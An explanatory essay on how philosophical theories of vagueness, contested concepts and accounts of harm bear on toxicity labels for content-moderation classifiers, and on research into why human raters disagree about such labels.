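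Timothy Williamson, the best-known epistemicist, explains the ignorance by how words get their meaning. In his view, the line depends on how all speakers of a language use the word, and tiny differences in use would have moved it. In *Reply to Yli-Vakkuri*, he writes that native speakers can't discriminate between a vague word's actual meaning and some of the meanings it could easily have had. Suppose the last harmless remark is number 46, and a rater calls number 47 harmful. She is right, but she would have said the same if usage had been slightly different and the line had fallen at 49. So she is right by luck, which Williamson doesn't count as knowledge.

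Sorensen is also an epistemicist, but he thinks the obstacle to knowledge is absolute. Weatherson (2003), in *Review of "Vagueness and Contradiction"*, explains that, for Sorensen, not even God could know whether 932 seconds after noon is still "noonish". Sorensen thinks that competent users of the word have to believe every "if" premise about it, including the false one, and that this belief keeps them from knowing the truth. Weatherson replies that even if this is good advice for people, it doesn't follow that God needs to believe a falsehood to have the concept.

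If epistemicists are right, the mild insult has a correct label, but no rater can know which label that is. So developers can't check either the training data or the classifier's answer.

Many people can't believe that messy habits of speech could fix such an exact line. Dougherty (2013), in *Vague Value*, argues that this objection is strong for "bald", where only usage could fix the boundary, and weaker for "orangutan", where nature may supply a boundary that speakers haven't located. Whether "harmful" is more like "bald" or "orangutan" depends on whether moral properties exist independently of how people think and talk. In his handbook chapter, Dougherty also reports the challenge that someone who can't decide whether an act is wrong would find it odd if an anthropologist resolved her dilemma by studying how her community uses the word "wrong".

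### Supervaluationism and the missing label

Supervaluationists think the meaning of a vague word is incomplete. A precisification is a sharp definition that respects all the word's clear cases, such as "harmful from remark 44 upwards". A sentence is true if it is true on every precisification, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither. "Remark 100 is harmful" is true, "remark 0 is harmful" is false, and "the mild insult is harmful" is neither.

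On this view the mild insult has no correct label, but a platform can still choose a label for it. Fine thinks gaps of this kind are special because people can close them by a linguistic decision that extends a word's meaning without changing it. One such decision can be simpler or more useful than another, or fit existing usage better, but it can't be true or false.

Labels for borderline remarks can still be inconsistent with one another. Fine imagines a blob on the border between pink and red. "The blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite, but "the blob is pink and red" is false, because no way of sharpening the two words makes both apply. Similarly, in the row of remarks, "remark 50 is harmful and remark 51 is not" is false however we sharpen "harmful", because any line that puts remark 50 on the harmful side puts the nastier remark 51 there too. A dataset with those two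 labels must contain a mistake, although neither label is a mistake on its own.

Supervaluationists answer the sorites by denying that all the "if" premises are true. Every precisification makes one of them false, but which one varies. So it is true that there is a last harmless remark, but it is not true of any particular remark that it is the last. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports a standard complaint about this result, which is that people normally expect a true claim that something exists to have a true instance.

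A similar problem arises with harms that many people cause together. In *Making a vague difference*, Gunnemyr (2024) discusses cases such as overfishing, where enough people acting in a certain way has bad consequences, although no single act seems to make things worse. He argues that epistemicism, supervaluationism and three-valued logic all entail a threshold in such cases, though not necessarily a perceptible one. The same seems to apply when a thousand people each post one mild jibe at the same person. By his argument, there is a number of jibes at which the pile-on becomes harmful, even if the target couldn't feel the difference between that number and one fewer.

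### Degrees of truth

According to *Vagueness in Predicates and Objects* (2023), many philosophers favour some form of supervaluationism, but the dominant approach among computer scientists is fuzzy logic, in which truth comes in degrees from 0 to 1. If "remark n is harmful" is true to degree n/100, the mild insult is harmful to degree 0.5, and 0.5 is the correct label for a classifier to learn.

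Degree theorists explain the sorites as an accumulation of tiny errors. A common rule, due to the logician Jan Łukasiewicz, gives "if p then q" the degree

min(1, 1 − p + q),

so that a conditional loses as much truth as its second half falls short of its first. "Remark 50 is not harmful" has degree 0.50 and "remark 51 is not harmful" has degree 0.49, so the premise that connects them has degree 0.99. Every "if" premise in the argument is 99% true, which is why each of them seems acceptable. But each step can lose 0.01, and a hundred steps lose everything.

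Classifier outputs and label distributions don't measure degrees of truth, although the idea of such degrees suits machine learning because both already use numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier may give a comment a 0.5 probability of being harmful because it can't distinguish a death threat from a film quotation, even though the comment is definitely one or the other. Raters may also split evenly over a piece of satire even though each of them is sure.

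Degree theorists also have to justify their numbers, and nothing obvious makes the mild insult harmful to degree 0.5 rather than 0.52. Critics add that the theory replaces one implausible sharp line with infinitely many, such as the line between sentences true to degree 0.323483925 and those that are truer. Under the usual rule for "and", a sentence is only as true as its less true half, so "Remark 50 is harmful and remark 51 is not" has degree 0.49. The theory therefore treats a pair of labels that no sensible rater would defend as almost half true.

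### Precisifications and the version space

Suppose everyone agrees that remarks 0 to 30 are harmless and remarks 70 to 100 are harmful. The first harmful remark under any precisification must then be one of remarks 31 to 70, so there are 40 possible places to draw the line.

| Remark | Lines that make it harmful | Supervaluationist verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 of 40 | not harmful |
| 40 | 10 of 40 | neither |
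| 50 (the mild insult) | 20 of 40 | neither |
| 60 | 30 of 40 | neither |
| 80 | 40 of 40 | harmful |

Now suppose that a learner trains only on the clear cases and considers only rules that draw one line along the row. Its version space, the set of rules that fit the training labels, contains the same 40 lines. The 40 rules all classify a given remark as harmful, all classify it as not harmful, or split, exactly as the precisifications do. An ambiguity detector would flag remarks 31 to 69, the same remarks that supervaluationists count as neither harmful nor harmless.

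But another label affects the two sets differently. *Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) describes the standard algorithm for version spaces, which tracks the set's boundaries and updates them with each new example. The boundaries here are 31 and 70. If a rater calls the mild insult harmful, they become 31 and 50, which eliminates half the rules. Six well-chosen labels are always enough to leave a single rule, and the ensemble would then agree about every remark in the row.

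All 40 precisifications would still be admissible, because admissibility depends on how English speakers in general use "harmful", and a few raters' forced choices do not change that. The set would shrink only if people began to use the word more strictly. So the models can become certain about the mild insult while the word stays as vague as before.

In *Supervaluationism about vagueness and indeterminacy*, List, Egré and Dietrich (2026) give a general framework that covers both sets. They study how to combine several "perspectives", each of which assigns truth-values to the same sentences, into one overall verdict. Perspectives can differ because meanings are unsettled or because information is incomplete, and the problem of combining them has the same structure either way. The paper's examples include baldness and a nineteenth-century lawsuit over whether whale oil is fish oil. The 40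 trained rules would be perspectives in the same sense.

Developers often combine an ensemble's answers by majority vote, but List and colleagues show that the resulting verdicts can be inconsistent. Suppose a personal attack is a remark that is both insulting and aimed at a particular person. One model judges that a comment is both, a second that it is insulting but not aimed at anyone, and a third that it is aimed at someone but not insulting. Two of the three models call the comment insulting and two call it aimed at someone, but only one calls it a personal attack, so the majority verdicts contradict the definition.

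List and colleagues prove that supervaluationism is the only way of combining perspectives that meets five modest conditions. Two of these are that the overall verdict on a sentence depends only on the perspectives' verdicts on that sentence, and that no perspective is wholly irrelevant. If every sentence must also be true or false, no method meets all the conditions. If we then drop the condition that no perspective is wholly irrelevant, a single perspective must decide everything. This fits epistemicism, the view that one precisification is correct and nobody knows which.

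It also fits the polite threat, except that there a person can tell the ensemble which rule is correct.

### Where the unclarity begins

The 40 lines depended on the assumption that remark 30 is the last clearly harmless one. But remark 31 is only slightly nastier, so it is hard to see how one could be clearly harmless and the other not. Twilight, the borderline between day and night, likewise has no clear beginning. Philosophers call this higher-order vagueness, meaning that "borderline case" itself has borderline cases.

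Higher-order vagueness is a problem for any theory with a third category between true and false, since the category replaces one sharp boundary with two. Supervaluationists face it as well, because it is vague which ways of making a term precise are admissible. If a platform gave its raters a third label, "borderline", they would probably hesitate over where to start using it.

Some philosophers think higher-order vagueness is an illusion. They point out that ordinary speakers never talk about borderline borderline cases. Defenders of higher-order vagueness reply that the phrase is meaningful but speakers avoid it because it is confusing.

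Philosophers also disagree about whether anyone is obliged to call a case borderline. Crispin Wright concludes that there are no definite borderline cases, and Raffman reports that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange. If they are right, a rater who firmly calls the mild insult harmful needn't be misusing the word. The opposing view is that a pupil who uses "noonish" but recognises no borderline cases of it hasn't learned what it means.

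In 1979, Israel Scheffler warned against calling any question unanswerable on the basis of what its words mean. A snake's tail begins where its rib cage ends, though people ask where it begins as if the question had no answer. Many physicists stopped asking whether heat is the absence of cold or cold the absence of heat after Ernst Mach ridiculed the question as indeterminate. Scheffler advised never giving up on such questions. Nobody follows this advice completely, because no one has time to pursue every question he would keep open.

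His warning applies to the mild insult, because the only evidence that it is an absolute borderline case is that nobody can think of anything else to find out. Detectives with twin suspects were once in the same position. If a platform classes a comment as vague too early, it will stop looking for the example or the fact about the exchange that would have settled the question.

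## Disputes over what counts as harm

Raters hesitate over the mild insult, but most are sure of their judgment of the mock headline in which a temple turns away its god. Members of the religion tend to call the headline harmful, while other raters tend to call it harmless, and people on both sides can give reasons. Here "harmful" seems to be a contested concept, meaning that people who use it have competing, reasoned views of what it covers.

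A concept can be contested without being vague. Suppose some raters count every joke about a god as harmful, while others count a joke as harmful only if it names a living person. Both rules are fairly precise, and both clearly apply to a headline that jokes about a god and names no living person, but they give it opposite labels.

A split among raters doesn't prove that they are in a dispute of this sort, because borderline cases divide people too. Constantinescu notes that the reasons for and against applying a vague word can leave one speaker torn or put two speakers on opposite sides. But people who disagree about a borderline case usually agree about the clear ones. Disputes over a contested concept may extend even to the clear cases, and Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, mentions this possibility as a way to tell contestability from vagueness. To many members of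 the religion, the headline is an obvious example of harm.

### Gallie's championship

In *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), the philosopher W. B. Gallie imagined a championship with no points system and no judges. The teams play a game like skittles, and the champions are whoever plays it best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others rely on height, swerve or spin. Each team's supporters think their team plays best, and they try to win over everybody else. They are arguing about what makes a team good as well as which team is best, so they could watch every match together and still disagree.

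Gallie thought that disputes about art, democracy, social justice and adherence to a religion never end, even though "perfectly respectable arguments and evidence" sustain them. Bowker (2026) observes in *When I say essentially contested concept* that people tend to treat such disagreement as a problem that sharper definitions or better data will solve. Gallie instead took it to be a defining feature of these concepts.

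He gave seven conditions, which "harmful" meets only in part.

| Gallie's condition | Does "harmful" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The concept credits something with a valued achievement | No, it marks something as bad |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes, if harm may stand in for achievement: a comment can frighten, humiliate or mislead |
| People can rank the parts differently | Yes: one rater looks at how much a remark hurts, another at whether it targets people or an institution |
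| Changing circumstances can alter what counts, in ways nobody can predict | Yes: printing people's home addresses seemed harmless when telephone directories did it |
| Each side knows that others contest its use, and understands something of their criteria | Usually in public debate, but perhaps not when a rater labels comments alone |
| All sides trace their use to an original exemplar whose authority they accept | Doubtful: people share clear cases, such as a broken arm, but no founding model |
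| Competition between the sides plausibly keeps up or improves on what the exemplar achieved | Doubtful, for the same reason |

It may not matter much that "harm" is not a term of praise. Pennanen, in *The Dual Character of Essentially Contested Concepts*, reads Gallie as concerned only with favourable appraisal, but reports that some commentators consider this restriction an unfortunate mistake. People who dispute whether the headline is harmful are usually also disputing whether it is good satire, and "good satire" is a term of praise.

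The missing exemplar matters more, because Gallie used that condition to answer the objection that the speed bowlers and the spin bowlers may be playing different games, which would make their argument about champions a muddle. He replied that they are playing the same game if they all modelled their play on the same earlier team and have stressed different things in it. Without something like a shared exemplar, the two groups of raters may only be using one word in two senses. If the members mean "insults what we hold sacred" and the others mean "makes somebody's life worse", both can be right, and the platform should ask two questions instead of one. But if they go on arguing about which of the two ought to count as harm, they have a real dispute.

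Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, defends Gallie's theory by treating the exemplar as its key, though other interpreters play the exemplar down or dismiss it. Pennanen still regards the unity of the concept as the main theoretical worry. On the traditional view, a concept is a definition that settles which things fall under it, so people who apply different criteria would have different concepts and couldn't be contesting the same one.

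Väyrynen instead disputes Gallie's suspicion that only words of appraisal could have several parts, be open to rival rankings of those parts and also be unpredictable in new circumstances. His counterexample is "painful". Suppose one day brings many hours of dull pain and another brings a few short bursts of severe pain. Which was more painful depends on how much weight intensity gets against duration, and neither the meaning of "painful" nor any measurement of the pain fixes those weights. Yet in his view the word doesn't itself express an evaluation. "Money" is similar, since economists define it as a medium of exchange, a unit of account and a store of value, and something can serve one of these functions without serving the others.

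If Väyrynen is right, people can dispute what counts as "harmful" endlessly simply because harm has several dimensions, and they could do so even if the word carried no moral charge. He also denies that such disputes must be endless. Doctors who are short of painkillers may have to agree on how to weigh the dimensions of pain to decide whom to treat, and they can do this without claiming to have discovered what "painful" really means. How hard a dispute is to settle depends largely on what is at stake. Two colleagues who share an office may argue for weeks about whether it is cold if one fears falling ill and the other fears sweating before a date.

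### Three accounts of harm

Many philosophers have tried to say exactly what harm is, and their definitions cover broken arms as well as hurtful remarks. Most of them build on one of these ideas:

- An event harms you if you would have been better off without it (the counterfactual account).
- An event harms you if it leaves you worse off than you were before (the temporal account).
- An event harms you if it puts you in a bad state, whatever the alternatives were (the bad-state account).

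The three accounts of harm usually agree. If a stranger punches you, you are worse off than you would have been otherwise, worse off than before, and in pain. Philosophers test the accounts on cases where they disagree.

One such case, from Rabenberg (2015), in *Harm*, involves pre-emption, where one harm prevents another. Jim breaks a man's arm, but if he hadn't, Joe would have torn it off at the same moment. On the counterfactual account, the break doesn't harm the man, because he isn't worse off than he would have been. Rabenberg finds this absurd, even if the man ought to be somewhat glad that it was Jim. On the other two accounts, the break does harm him, because his arm was sound a moment earlier and a broken arm is bad to have.

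Ben Bradley gives an example of failing to benefit someone. Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but decides to keep them. If he had given them to Robin, Robin would have been better off, so on the counterfactual account the decision harms him. On the temporal account it doesn't, because Robin has lost nothing, and lacking someone else's golf clubs is hardly a bad state. Bradley thinks Robin suffers no harm, but some defenders of the counterfactual account accept that he does. Johansson and Risberg write in *A Simple Analysis of Harm* that the case is unclear enough that suspending judgment may be the most reasonable response.

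Two more of Rabenberg's examples are problems for the other accounts. In one, Bob would get over his cold today, but somebody warms the room, which keeps the germs alive another day. Bob gets no worse, so he isn't harmed on the temporal account, though Rabenberg thinks he was plainly harmed. In the other, which Rabenberg takes from Matthew Hanser, a brain injury reduces a genius to average intelligence. Losing genius is surely a harm, even though average intelligence isn't a bad state.

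| Case | Counterfactual account | Temporal account | Bad-state account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jim breaks the arm that Joe would have torn off | no harm | harm | harm |
| Batman keeps the golf clubs | harm | no harm | no harm |
| A warm room prolongs Bob's cold | harm | no harm | harm |
| An injury leaves a genius with average intelligence | harm | harm | no harm |

On Rabenberg's own account, somebody suffers harm if she becomes worse off in some respect than she was, or if something stops her from getting better in a respect in which she is badly off, and she stays badly off. This gives the verdicts he wants on Bob, the genius and the broken arm. It also seems to imply that Batman doesn't harm Robin, at least if Robin wasn't badly off for lack of golf clubs. But if the dead are in no state at all, then dying leaves nobody worse off than before, and Rabenberg can't count it as an ordinary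 harm. He replies that most of the rival accounts have the same difficulty.

Some defenders of the counterfactual account say that context determines the comparison. On this view, Jim harms the man compared with leaving him alone, but not compared with what Joe would have done. Johansson and Risberg object that "harmful" doesn't depend on context in this way. A 190-centimetre man is tall among his colleagues but not among basketball players, whereas a mosquito bite remains harmful even in a conversation about fatal accidents.

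These accounts can also disagree about the satire. Suppose the headline upsets a believer for an afternoon, but the site would otherwise have shown her another joke that stung just as much. She is worse off than she was that morning, but no worse off than she would have been. Whether an afternoon's distress counts as a bad state depends on where the threshold lies. Three raters who agreed about all these facts could therefore each follow a different account and give different labels. Few raters hold a worked-out theory of harm, but they may well lean towards different comparisons without noticing.

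### Bradley's proposal to drop the concept

Bradley concluded in 2012 that moral philosophers should stop using the concept of harm and let it "go the way of phlogiston", the substance that chemists once thought burning things released. All the usual accounts of harm face serious counterexamples, and he took this to show that the concept is a "Frankensteinian jumble". He also suspected that people are more likely to call an act harmful if they already think it wrong, which would make their judgments about cases poor evidence for any theory of harm.

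Rabenberg replies that harm could still exist even if moral theory can do without the word. Phlogiston is different, because chemists deny that it exists.

Johansson and Risberg give a fuller reply to the argument that harm is a jumble because the existing accounts of it fail. Some of those accounts fail by counting too much as harm, they say, and adding further conditions with "or" would only count more. If moral feeling distorts judgments about harm, a theorist also has a reason to set aside some of the judgments that conflict with a simple account. Their own simple account is that to harm someone is to adversely affect her well-being. Jim's act does that whatever Joe would have done. It is unclear whether Batman's decision does, and they count this in favour of their definition because the case itself seemed unclear.

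They concede that their analysis is less informative than its rivals. It would be of little use to a moderator, because the two groups of raters could both accept it and still disagree about whether the headline adversely affects anyone's well-being, especially if the believers think living among people who respect the sacred is part of a good life.

Bradley's suspicion about moral judgment also applies to the labels. A believer may label the headline harmful because she thinks mocking gods is wrong, and an outsider may label it harmless because he thinks the temples deserve the mockery. Both raters would then be recording moral judgments.

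### Harm that depends on a moral theory

The philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* that "harm" gets its specific meaning from the moral theory in which it is used. He held that one person harms another by denying him what he is due, even if this leaves him no worse off than before. On this view, if Batman keeps golf clubs he had meant to give Robin, nobody can decide whether he harmed Robin without knowing whether he owed him the clubs.

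John Stuart Mill's harm principle allows the state to interfere with people's choices only to prevent harm to others. Many liberals use it to work out what rights people have. Tahzib argues in *What is the Explanatory Role of the Harm Principle* that the principle can't explain those rights if we must know them before we can say what harms people. Calling an act harmful would then state a conclusion about whether to forbid it without giving a reason for that conclusion.

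Tahzib shows that such a principle can be used to defend very different policies. Raz used it to defend a government that promotes worthwhile ways of life. A theocrat could use the same form of argument to say that people have an interest in eternal salvation, that the state therefore has a duty to combat heresy, and that neglecting this duty harms them. Tahzib thinks a further test is needed to exclude such cases, such as admitting only theories that are at least minimally plausible.

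Whether the headline is harmful also depends on what protection people are entitled to. If believers are entitled to protection from mockery of what they hold sacred, publishing it harms them even if no one is upset. If they aren't, their distress is real but isn't a harm anyone has done to them. Raters can disagree about this while agreeing on the facts and the meanings of words, and more information about how believers felt wouldn't resolve their disagreement.

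Tahzib accepts Raz's approach and concludes that philosophers would do better to set "harm" aside and compare the underlying theories directly. Bradley gives similar advice for a different reason. Bradley thinks nobody has a good account of harm, while Tahzib thinks a good account is available but makes the word almost useless.

Rabenberg, by contrast, wants an account of harm that doesn't presuppose that harming is wrong, so that a justified operation can still harm the patient in some respect. His view fits common usage better, since surgeons speak of the harm they have to cause. However, a platform's harm policy usually prohibits certain posts, so its use of "harm" seems closer to Raz's.

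### Disputes that may have no answer

Russ Shafer-Landau proposed in 1994 that some moral questions have no determinate answer, so even ideally reasonable people might not agree on them. If the headline raises one of these questions, two groups could hear each other's reasons and still disagree without either being wrong. Critics of objective morality point to disputes that never end, and Shafer-Landau wanted to explain how such disputes are possible if there are moral truths.

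Derek Parfit made a similar suggestion, comparing moral questions to the question of whether a man is bald. Some men are neither bald nor not bald. Parfit wrote that when people argue about whether an act is wrong, they may mistakenly assume that it must be either wrong or not wrong, and that they might often stop disagreeing if they gave up that assumption.

Constantinescu reports that Ronald Dworkin long held that every legal question has a determinate answer, and later extended this view to ethics. Dworkin distinguished being uncertain from judging that there is no answer. Someone who finds the arguments on both sides equally strong may say that she doesn't know. If she says that neither side is right, she is making a further claim about morality, and she needs an argument for it just as the two sides need arguments for theirs.

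If a platform's raters split evenly over a headline and it records the case as indeterminate, it may think it has stayed neutral, but it has in effect told both the believers and the outsiders that they are mistaken. The split alone doesn't support that verdict, since people can also divide evenly over questions that have answers.

Constantinescu raises a different problem for Shafer-Landau. He thinks that moral words are vague, but argues that this is hard to accept for philosophers who believe moral properties are independent of our minds and can't be reduced to natural ones. If those properties are vague, he argues, they depend on minds or reduce to natural properties. If they are sharp, there are exact moral boundaries that nobody can know, and it is hard to see how facts about them could give people reasons to act. People who believe that moral standards come from human practices can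 still use the indeterminacy explanation, because his argument doesn't apply to them.

That explanation fits the mild insult better than the headline. The rater who hesitates over the insult can probably be persuaded that it has no definite label, because it already seems that way to her. To accept the same about the headline, the believer and the outsider would each have to give up a judgment they are sure of.

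Supervaluationism could still apply to the headline if the ordinary meaning of "harmful" allows both the believers' weighting and the outsiders'. The headline would then be harmful on some acceptable ways of making the word precise and harmless on others, so a supervaluationist would say that neither label definitely applies, even though no rater hesitates. In that sense, a contested case would also be a borderline case. But this only addresses what English speakers mean by "harmful". The raters may reply that they are arguing about which weighting is better, and the word's ordinary meaning doesn't settle that.

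Gallie thought such an argument could be rational even if it never ends. In his example, a wavering supporter of one team sees another team play brilliantly and changes sides. Committed supporters of other teams don't switch, but some recognize how good the performance was and expect their own team to respond. Similarly, an outsider who is unsure about the headline might learn that vandals have been quoting it on temple walls, or an unsure believer might learn that worshippers have told the same joke about greedy priests for generations. Either could reasonably change her mind, and people on the other side could see why.

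A rater who knows everything relevant about the mild insult has nothing comparable left to discover. If she settles on a label, it will probably be because she had to choose one. So a platform has a reason to let people argue about the headline before it makes a rule, even if it expects no consensus, but further argument about the insult would probably waste time. Gallie admitted that telling people their dispute is endless may lead some of them to give up persuasion and try to eliminate their opponents, but he thought that recognising that it is endless should more often improve their arguments.

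### Concept creep

What counts as harm also changes over time. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam named the widening of psychology's concepts of harm over recent decades "concept creep". He examined abuse, bullying, trauma, mental disorder, addiction and prejudice, and found that these concepts had spread to new kinds of cases and to milder ones. "Bullying", for example, once meant repeated, deliberate aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. Researchers later applied the term to adults at work and to online messages, and some relaxed the requirements that the aggression be repeated and that the bully have more power.

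Haslam's evidence mainly concerns the vocabulary of psychologists, and the people who rate comments may not have changed their usage at the same pace. A wider concept of harm also does not always replace the old one. Some of the widening may come from discovery, as when researchers find that insults can do lasting damage that their predecessors overlooked. In that case, the earlier labels were wrong by the labelers' own standards. If people have instead come to care about milder injuries, the earlier labels were correct for their time.

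The headline's label could change in either way. Suppose raters once counted only threats against believers as harmful, and now also count contempt for what believers hold sacred. Models trained on labels from both periods may split five to five on the headline, even if the raters in each period all agreed about it.

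## What raters' disagreement about toxicity consists of

Raters can disagree about a comment even when "harmful" is neither vague nor contested in that case. One rater may have clicked the wrong button, misunderstood slang, or read a reply without the message it answered. Disagreement is evidence of vagueness or dispute only once these other causes are ruled out, and researchers have tried several ways to do this.

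An annotation error is a label given for an invalid reason, such as inattention or a misread instruction. Human label variation, a term that the language researcher Barbara Plank introduced in 2022, means that people give one item different labels, each for a valid reason. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (Xu, T.Y.S.S and Plank, 2025) cites an analysis of two datasets in which people compared chatbot answers. Raters disagreed on over 30% of the examples, and fewer than a quarter of those disagreements were pure error. The share of pure error may well differ for toxicity labels.

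### Causes of a split

In *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023) surveyed the research on toxicity labels and grouped the causes of disagreement into four categories: differences between raters, difficulties in the comments, unclear instructions and randomness.

Some errors are slips, such as misclicks, and others come from haste. Raters who want to earn money faster may look for swearwords instead of reading, and so miss a polite threat or one nasty sentence in a long comment. The classifier then learns from these labels to equate swearing with toxicity, and adding raters who work the same way would only reinforce this. But a label based on a swearword isn't always an error, because some raters sincerely think certain words are toxic wherever they appear.

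Unclear instructions also cause disagreement. Some instructions only list the possible labels, so raters have to decide for themselves how to label a comment that quotes abuse to condemn it. Some raters call it toxic because it contains toxic text, while others call it harmless because its author is objecting to that text.

Zhang and colleagues count missing context as a fault in the instructions too, since whoever sets the task chooses what the raters see. Raters guess the missing context, so one may excuse a harsh comment as a reply to an earlier insult, while another, who imagines no insult, won't.

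Raters' backgrounds can affect their judgments through differences in knowledge or opinion. Some people use a VPN to pose as Americans because American raters earn more, and then misread American expressions. Others don't recognise an insult in a second language or in deliberately garbled spelling. A rater who knows the expression would settle these cases. Raters who know the same things can still judge differently because their opinions differ. Zhang and colleagues welcome this variety up to a point, but they also mention the sports fan who finds an insult to his own team toxic and the same insult to its rivals harmless.

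Zhang and colleagues classify borderline comments under randomness, because one rater may label the same comment differently each time. They attribute this variation partly to rating scales that offer no good way to mark a comment as slightly toxic. In 2023 they knew of no research on this kind of variation.

They also divide disagreement into a reducible part, which shrinks as raters get more time, context or expertise, and an irreducible part, which doesn't.

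| Cause | Example | What would remove the split |
|---|---|---|
| Error | A hurried rater looks for swearwords and passes the polite threat | More time or a more careful rater |
| Unclear instructions | A comment quotes abuse to condemn it | A rule about quotations |
| Missing context | "See you on Friday" | The earlier messages |
| Background: knowledge | A slur in a language that most raters don't speak | A rater who speaks it |
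| Background: opinion | The satire about the temple | Nothing, if the raters stay the same |
| Borderline content | The mild insult | Nothing that anyone has thought of |

Unlike with the other remedies, raters who follow the rule about quotations will agree even if they don't think it is a good rule.

### Asking the same rater twice

If a rater labels a comment "toxic" today and "not toxic" next week, at least one of the labels doesn't express a settled opinion. *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (Gordon, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) uses this idea to separate raters' opinions from noise. It defines a rater's primary label as the one she would give most often if she labelled the same item many times. The flip rate is the probability that any one of her labels differs from her primary label. It can be estimated from the repeated questions that many datasets already include to check that raters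 were paying attention. For datasets without repeats, Gordon and colleagues estimate it from patterns in the whole table of raters and items.

A simplified version with two labels shows how the correction works. If each label flips independently with probability f, a rater contradicts herself on a repeated question with probability 2f(1 − f). Raters who contradict themselves on 18% of repeated comments therefore have a flip rate of 0.1. If a share p of raters have the primary label "toxic", the share of labels that are "toxic" is

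q = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f, which gives p = (q − f) / (1 − 2f).

With f = 0.1, a comment with 10% "toxic" labels may have no rater who thinks it is toxic. If 30% of the labels are "toxic", about 25% of raters think it is, so most of that disagreement is real.

Gordon and colleagues then compared classifiers with each rater's primary label instead of the majority label. Jigsaw, the Google unit behind the Perspective API, had reported that the best models for its toxicity task scored 0.95 on a ranking measure where guessing scores 0.5. The corrected figure, which dates from 2021, was 0.73. This is a ceiling, though it is sometimes taken for the true score of those models. Even a perfect predictor of the majority label would score only 0.73, because a single verdict on a comment that divides people 60 to 40 is wrong for the 40. The ceiling depends on how far the raters were divided, so a better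 model could not have raised it. The correction made little difference for tasks such as recognising objects in photographs.

The correction removes hesitation as well as errors. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, lists ambivalence alongside inconsistency and misunderstanding as noise that the method filters out. A rater who is torn over the mild insult may call it harmful half the time. Her flip rate is then 0.5, and the formula above breaks down because 1 − 2f is zero. She has no primary label to recover, possibly because the remark is a borderline case. Asking raters twice is a good way to find disputes between people with settled opinions, but it can discard the evidence of vagueness.

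Researchers should be able to keep that evidence by checking where the flips occur. Misclicks should be spread roughly evenly over all comments, while hesitation should be concentrated on particular ones. Testing this would require many raters to label the same comments more than once, and few datasets include such repeated labels.

### Asking raters to judge reasons

An annotation error is a label given for a bad reason, so another approach is to collect raters' reasons for their labels. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) did this in *VariErr NLI* for natural language inference, where raters decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

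Four raters labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence explanation for each label. They could give a pair more than one label. At least a month later, the same raters saw all 1,933 labels and explanations, including their own, without names attached, and judged whether each explanation made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if everyone who gave it later rejected their own explanation.

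One pair concerned newspaper preprints. The first sentence gave a price that might be as low as 5 or 6 cents, and the second put it at as much as $5. One rater thought the second sentence followed from the first, but a month later she rejected her own explanation, and so did everybody else. Another thought the sentences contradicted each other. She also changed her mind, although two of the other three accepted her explanation. Two raters answered "neither" because the text gives no upper limit, and everybody accepted their explanations. By the definition above, this pair has one correct label and two errors.

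| | All labels | Labels whose authors stood by them | Labels that at least two of the other three accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels with explanations | 1,933 | 1,712 | 1,601 |
| Different labels per pair | 1.76 | 1.50 | 1.28 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |

Removing the errors raised agreement a good deal, but many pairs still had more than one valid label. Weber-Genzel and colleagues chose pairs that had divided earlier raters, so the figures don't describe typical pairs. The method also depends on the raters' memories and standards. A rater may stand by a poor explanation out of stubbornness, or abandon a good one after seeing that no other rater agreed with her.

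Toxicity raters could do the same exercise. For the mild insult, one might write "it calls somebody stupid" and another "it is ordinary sarcasm". Raters would probably stand by their own reasons for both the insult and the satire, but they might accept each other's reasons about the insult and reject them about the satire. That difference would be useful to record. VariErr can't show whether this would happen, because its sentences were not about harm.

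### Four sources of variation

In April 2026, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, proposed a statistical model that combines these ideas. They treat labelling as measurement, in the way psychologists treat a test score as a true score plus error. The label that rater i gives item j on occasion t depends on

- μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, the item's shared meaning plus this rater's own stable interpretation of it;
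- βⱼ, how difficult or ambiguous the item is for everybody;
- ρᵢ, the rater's lasting habits, such as carelessness or a tendency to miss subtle cues;
- σᵢⱼₜ, passing circumstances such as tiredness.

They illustrate the four sources of variation with invented ratings of offensiveness.

| Source | Remark | What two raters do |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretation (δ) | "You're being ridiculous." | One always calls it offensive, the other never does, and each stands by her answer |
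| Ambiguity (β) | "Oh, that's just perfect." | Each changes her answer, and neither stands by either one |
| Habit (ρ) | "Whatever you say, boss." | Both find sarcasm offensive, but one regularly misses it |
| Circumstances (σ) | "That's the dumbest thing I've ever heard." | Neither finds it offensive, but one slips once |

Raters would treat the satire like "You're being ridiculous" and the mild insult like "Oh, that's just perfect". The model therefore has separate terms for disputes and borderline cases, which a plain label distribution can't separate. However, β covers everything that makes an item hard. Reading the rest of the conversation might make "Oh, that's just perfect" clear to a rater, but it would not make the mild insult clear.

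Chew and colleagues tested the model on VariErr, not on toxicity labels. In one analysis, they estimated what determines whether a judge accepts someone's label. Of the variance attributed to four components, about 49% came from the judge's strictness, 40% from the item, 10% from the particular pairing of labeller and judge, and 1% from the labeller. They conclude that stable differences between raters describe these data better than a single shared truth with some hard items.

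The evidence for that conclusion is mixed. By Chew and colleagues' own criterion, differences between labellers and between pairings should far outweigh differences between items, but here these differences are much smaller. The large component is the strictness of individual judges, and a judge can be strict about explanations without having a particular view of the items. There were also only four judges. Chew and colleagues warn that two raters may agree consistently because they share a shortcut or had the same training. They present their result as evidence for genuine variation rather than proof.

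### Raters' identities and attitudes

Raters often disagree about toxicity. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, raters disagreed in some way about 85% of comments. Even when they all agreed that a comment was toxic, they disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. Personal experience of harassment affected their ratings. Many researchers have therefore asked whether raters' identities explain the disagreement.

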